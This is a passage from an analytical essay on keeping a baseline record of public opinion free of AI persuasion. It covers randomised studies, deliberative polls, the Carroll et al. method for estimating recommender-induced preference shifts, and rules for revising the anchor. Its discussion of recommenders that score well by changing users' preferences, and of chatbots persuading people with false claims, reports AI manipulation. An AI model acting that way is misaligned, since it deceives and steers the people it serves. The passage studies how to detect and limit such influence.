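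Random assignment deals with self-selection better. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a month-long study, conducted with OpenAI, in which participants talked to an AI every day about randomly assigned kinds of topics. The study looked at preferences such as whether to confide in an AI or a person, but the same design would also work for moral and political opinions. Researchers could also pay a random half of a panel to give up chatbots. A month would be too short, since more than a third of a single conversation's effect can last that long. Participants would also still hear AI's arguments from other people.

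### Deliberation without AI

A curator could try to weaken AI's effect on people's opinions before recording them, instead of estimating that effect. In a deliberative poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers gather a random sample of citizens for a weekend, give them balanced briefing papers, let them question experts, and survey them before and after. For an anchor, the organisers would also keep chatbots out of the room and prepare the papers without them.

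This could help with one weakness that Hackenburg and colleagues found. A persuader's share of false claims barely correlated with whether participants felt their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). People with two days and access to experts can check false claims that they didn't notice in a 14-minute chat.

The method assumes that opinions people got from AI are less likely to survive discussion than their other opinions. This seems plausible for opinions that rest on false claims, but opinions that rest on an AI's accurate but one-sided selection of facts could easily survive. If most participants have read the same chatbot's arguments, they may repeat them to each other and take the agreement as confirmation. Experts who used AI to prepare could make this problem worse.

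A shift in opinion over the weekend also doesn't measure how much AI had influenced people, because discussion changes opinions anyway. The organisers influence opinions too, through the briefing papers and their choice of experts. Deliberation is therefore best used to find out which changes of opinion people can defend after hearing the other side, and it is too expensive for more than a few important questions.

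### Estimating change without the system

Two years before the analysis of Bob and Derek, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict how preferences would develop without a system's steering. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on what users saw and chose in the past, so that it learns how their preferences change.
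2. Use the model to simulate the same users with a recommender that shows items at random. The resulting changes stand in for "natural" ones.
3. Train the real recommender to choose items that users would value under their current preferences, their initial preferences and their simulated natural preferences.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The table shows how highly users would value the items they chose, by each of the three standards.

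| Recommender, trained for the long term | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for current preferences | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Rewarded for all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender scored well largely by changing what users wanted. The second scored somewhat lower but stayed much closer to what users would otherwise have wanted.

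These results used the true rules by which the simulated users' preferences changed. When Carroll and colleagues trained on a learned model of those changes instead, the model estimated a total of 7.17 for the first kind of recommender, which manipulated its users. That was more than double the true total of 3.36. The estimate for the second kind was close (15.15 compared with 15.52), and the model still ranked the two correctly.

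To update an anchor this way, a developer would add the simulated natural change to the old record. The main difficulty is that random recommendations aren't the same as no recommendations, and a chatbot has no obvious random version. A developer might randomly assign users to assistants with different political leanings and compare how their opinions change. This would show the effect of each leaning, but not the effect of a bias that all the assistants share.

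The method also requires an accurate account of how people's choices reflect their preferences. It needs past data from varied systems too, because if nearly all the data comes from people who already use one company's assistant, the model may treat that company's influence as part of natural change. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that their results will carry over to real users, whose preferences also depend on beliefs and events that the simulation left out.

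### Rules for revising the record

Whichever method supplies the estimate, a developer needs a rule for how far new answers may move the anchor. Two simple rules sound alike but behave very differently:

A: new anchor = 80% · original record + 20% · newest survey

B: new anchor = 80% · previous anchor + 20% · newest survey

Suppose the developer applies the rule every year and opinion moves by one point a year for 20 years.

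| Rule | Movement of the anchor after 20 years |
|---|---|
| No revision | 0 points |
| A, fixed weight on the original record | 4 points |
| B, fixed weight on the previous anchor | 16 points |
| Newest survey only | 20 points |

Under rule B, the original record loses a fifth of its remaining weight every year, so the anchor eventually follows opinion with a delay of about four years. This reduces the effect of a short campaign but lets slow, steady AI influence through. Rule A keeps out 80 per cent of that influence however long it lasts, but it also keeps out 80 per cent of genuine change, so it suits questions on which the developer has strong reason to suspect AI influence.

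Limiting how fast the anchor can be revised has a similar flaw. American support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.5 percentage points a year, and any limit that let the anchor keep pace with that change would also allow an AI-driven shift of one point a year.

A better rule would treat each question separately and accept only the most cautious credible estimate of people's own share of the change. In the panel example, support rose from 47 to 54 per cent, and people's own share was either 5 points or 2. The developer would move the anchor to 49 per cent for now. If the true share was 5 points, the anchor is 3 points out of date. If it was 2, accepting the full survey result would have built 5 points of AI influence into the target. Later evidence, such as a deliberative poll, could justify moving the anchor further.

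Developers can also check the direction of a change by keeping a dated record of the positions their own models took and seeing whether public opinion has moved towards them. A shift away from those positions is unlikely to come from direct persuasion by the models, though it could be a reaction against AI. A shift towards them is weak evidence of persuasion on its own, because the models also learn from the public.

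Developers shouldn't choose the estimates, since a company could pick the one that best suits its model. An outside body could set the rule before the survey, run the panel and publish the unadjusted answers next to the revised anchor. That would keep the developer from steering the revision directly, but the panel could still include people who use the developer's model.

The rule also needs an old record to start from. For questions about AI itself, the first careful survey will have to serve as that record, even if AI has influenced its answers.
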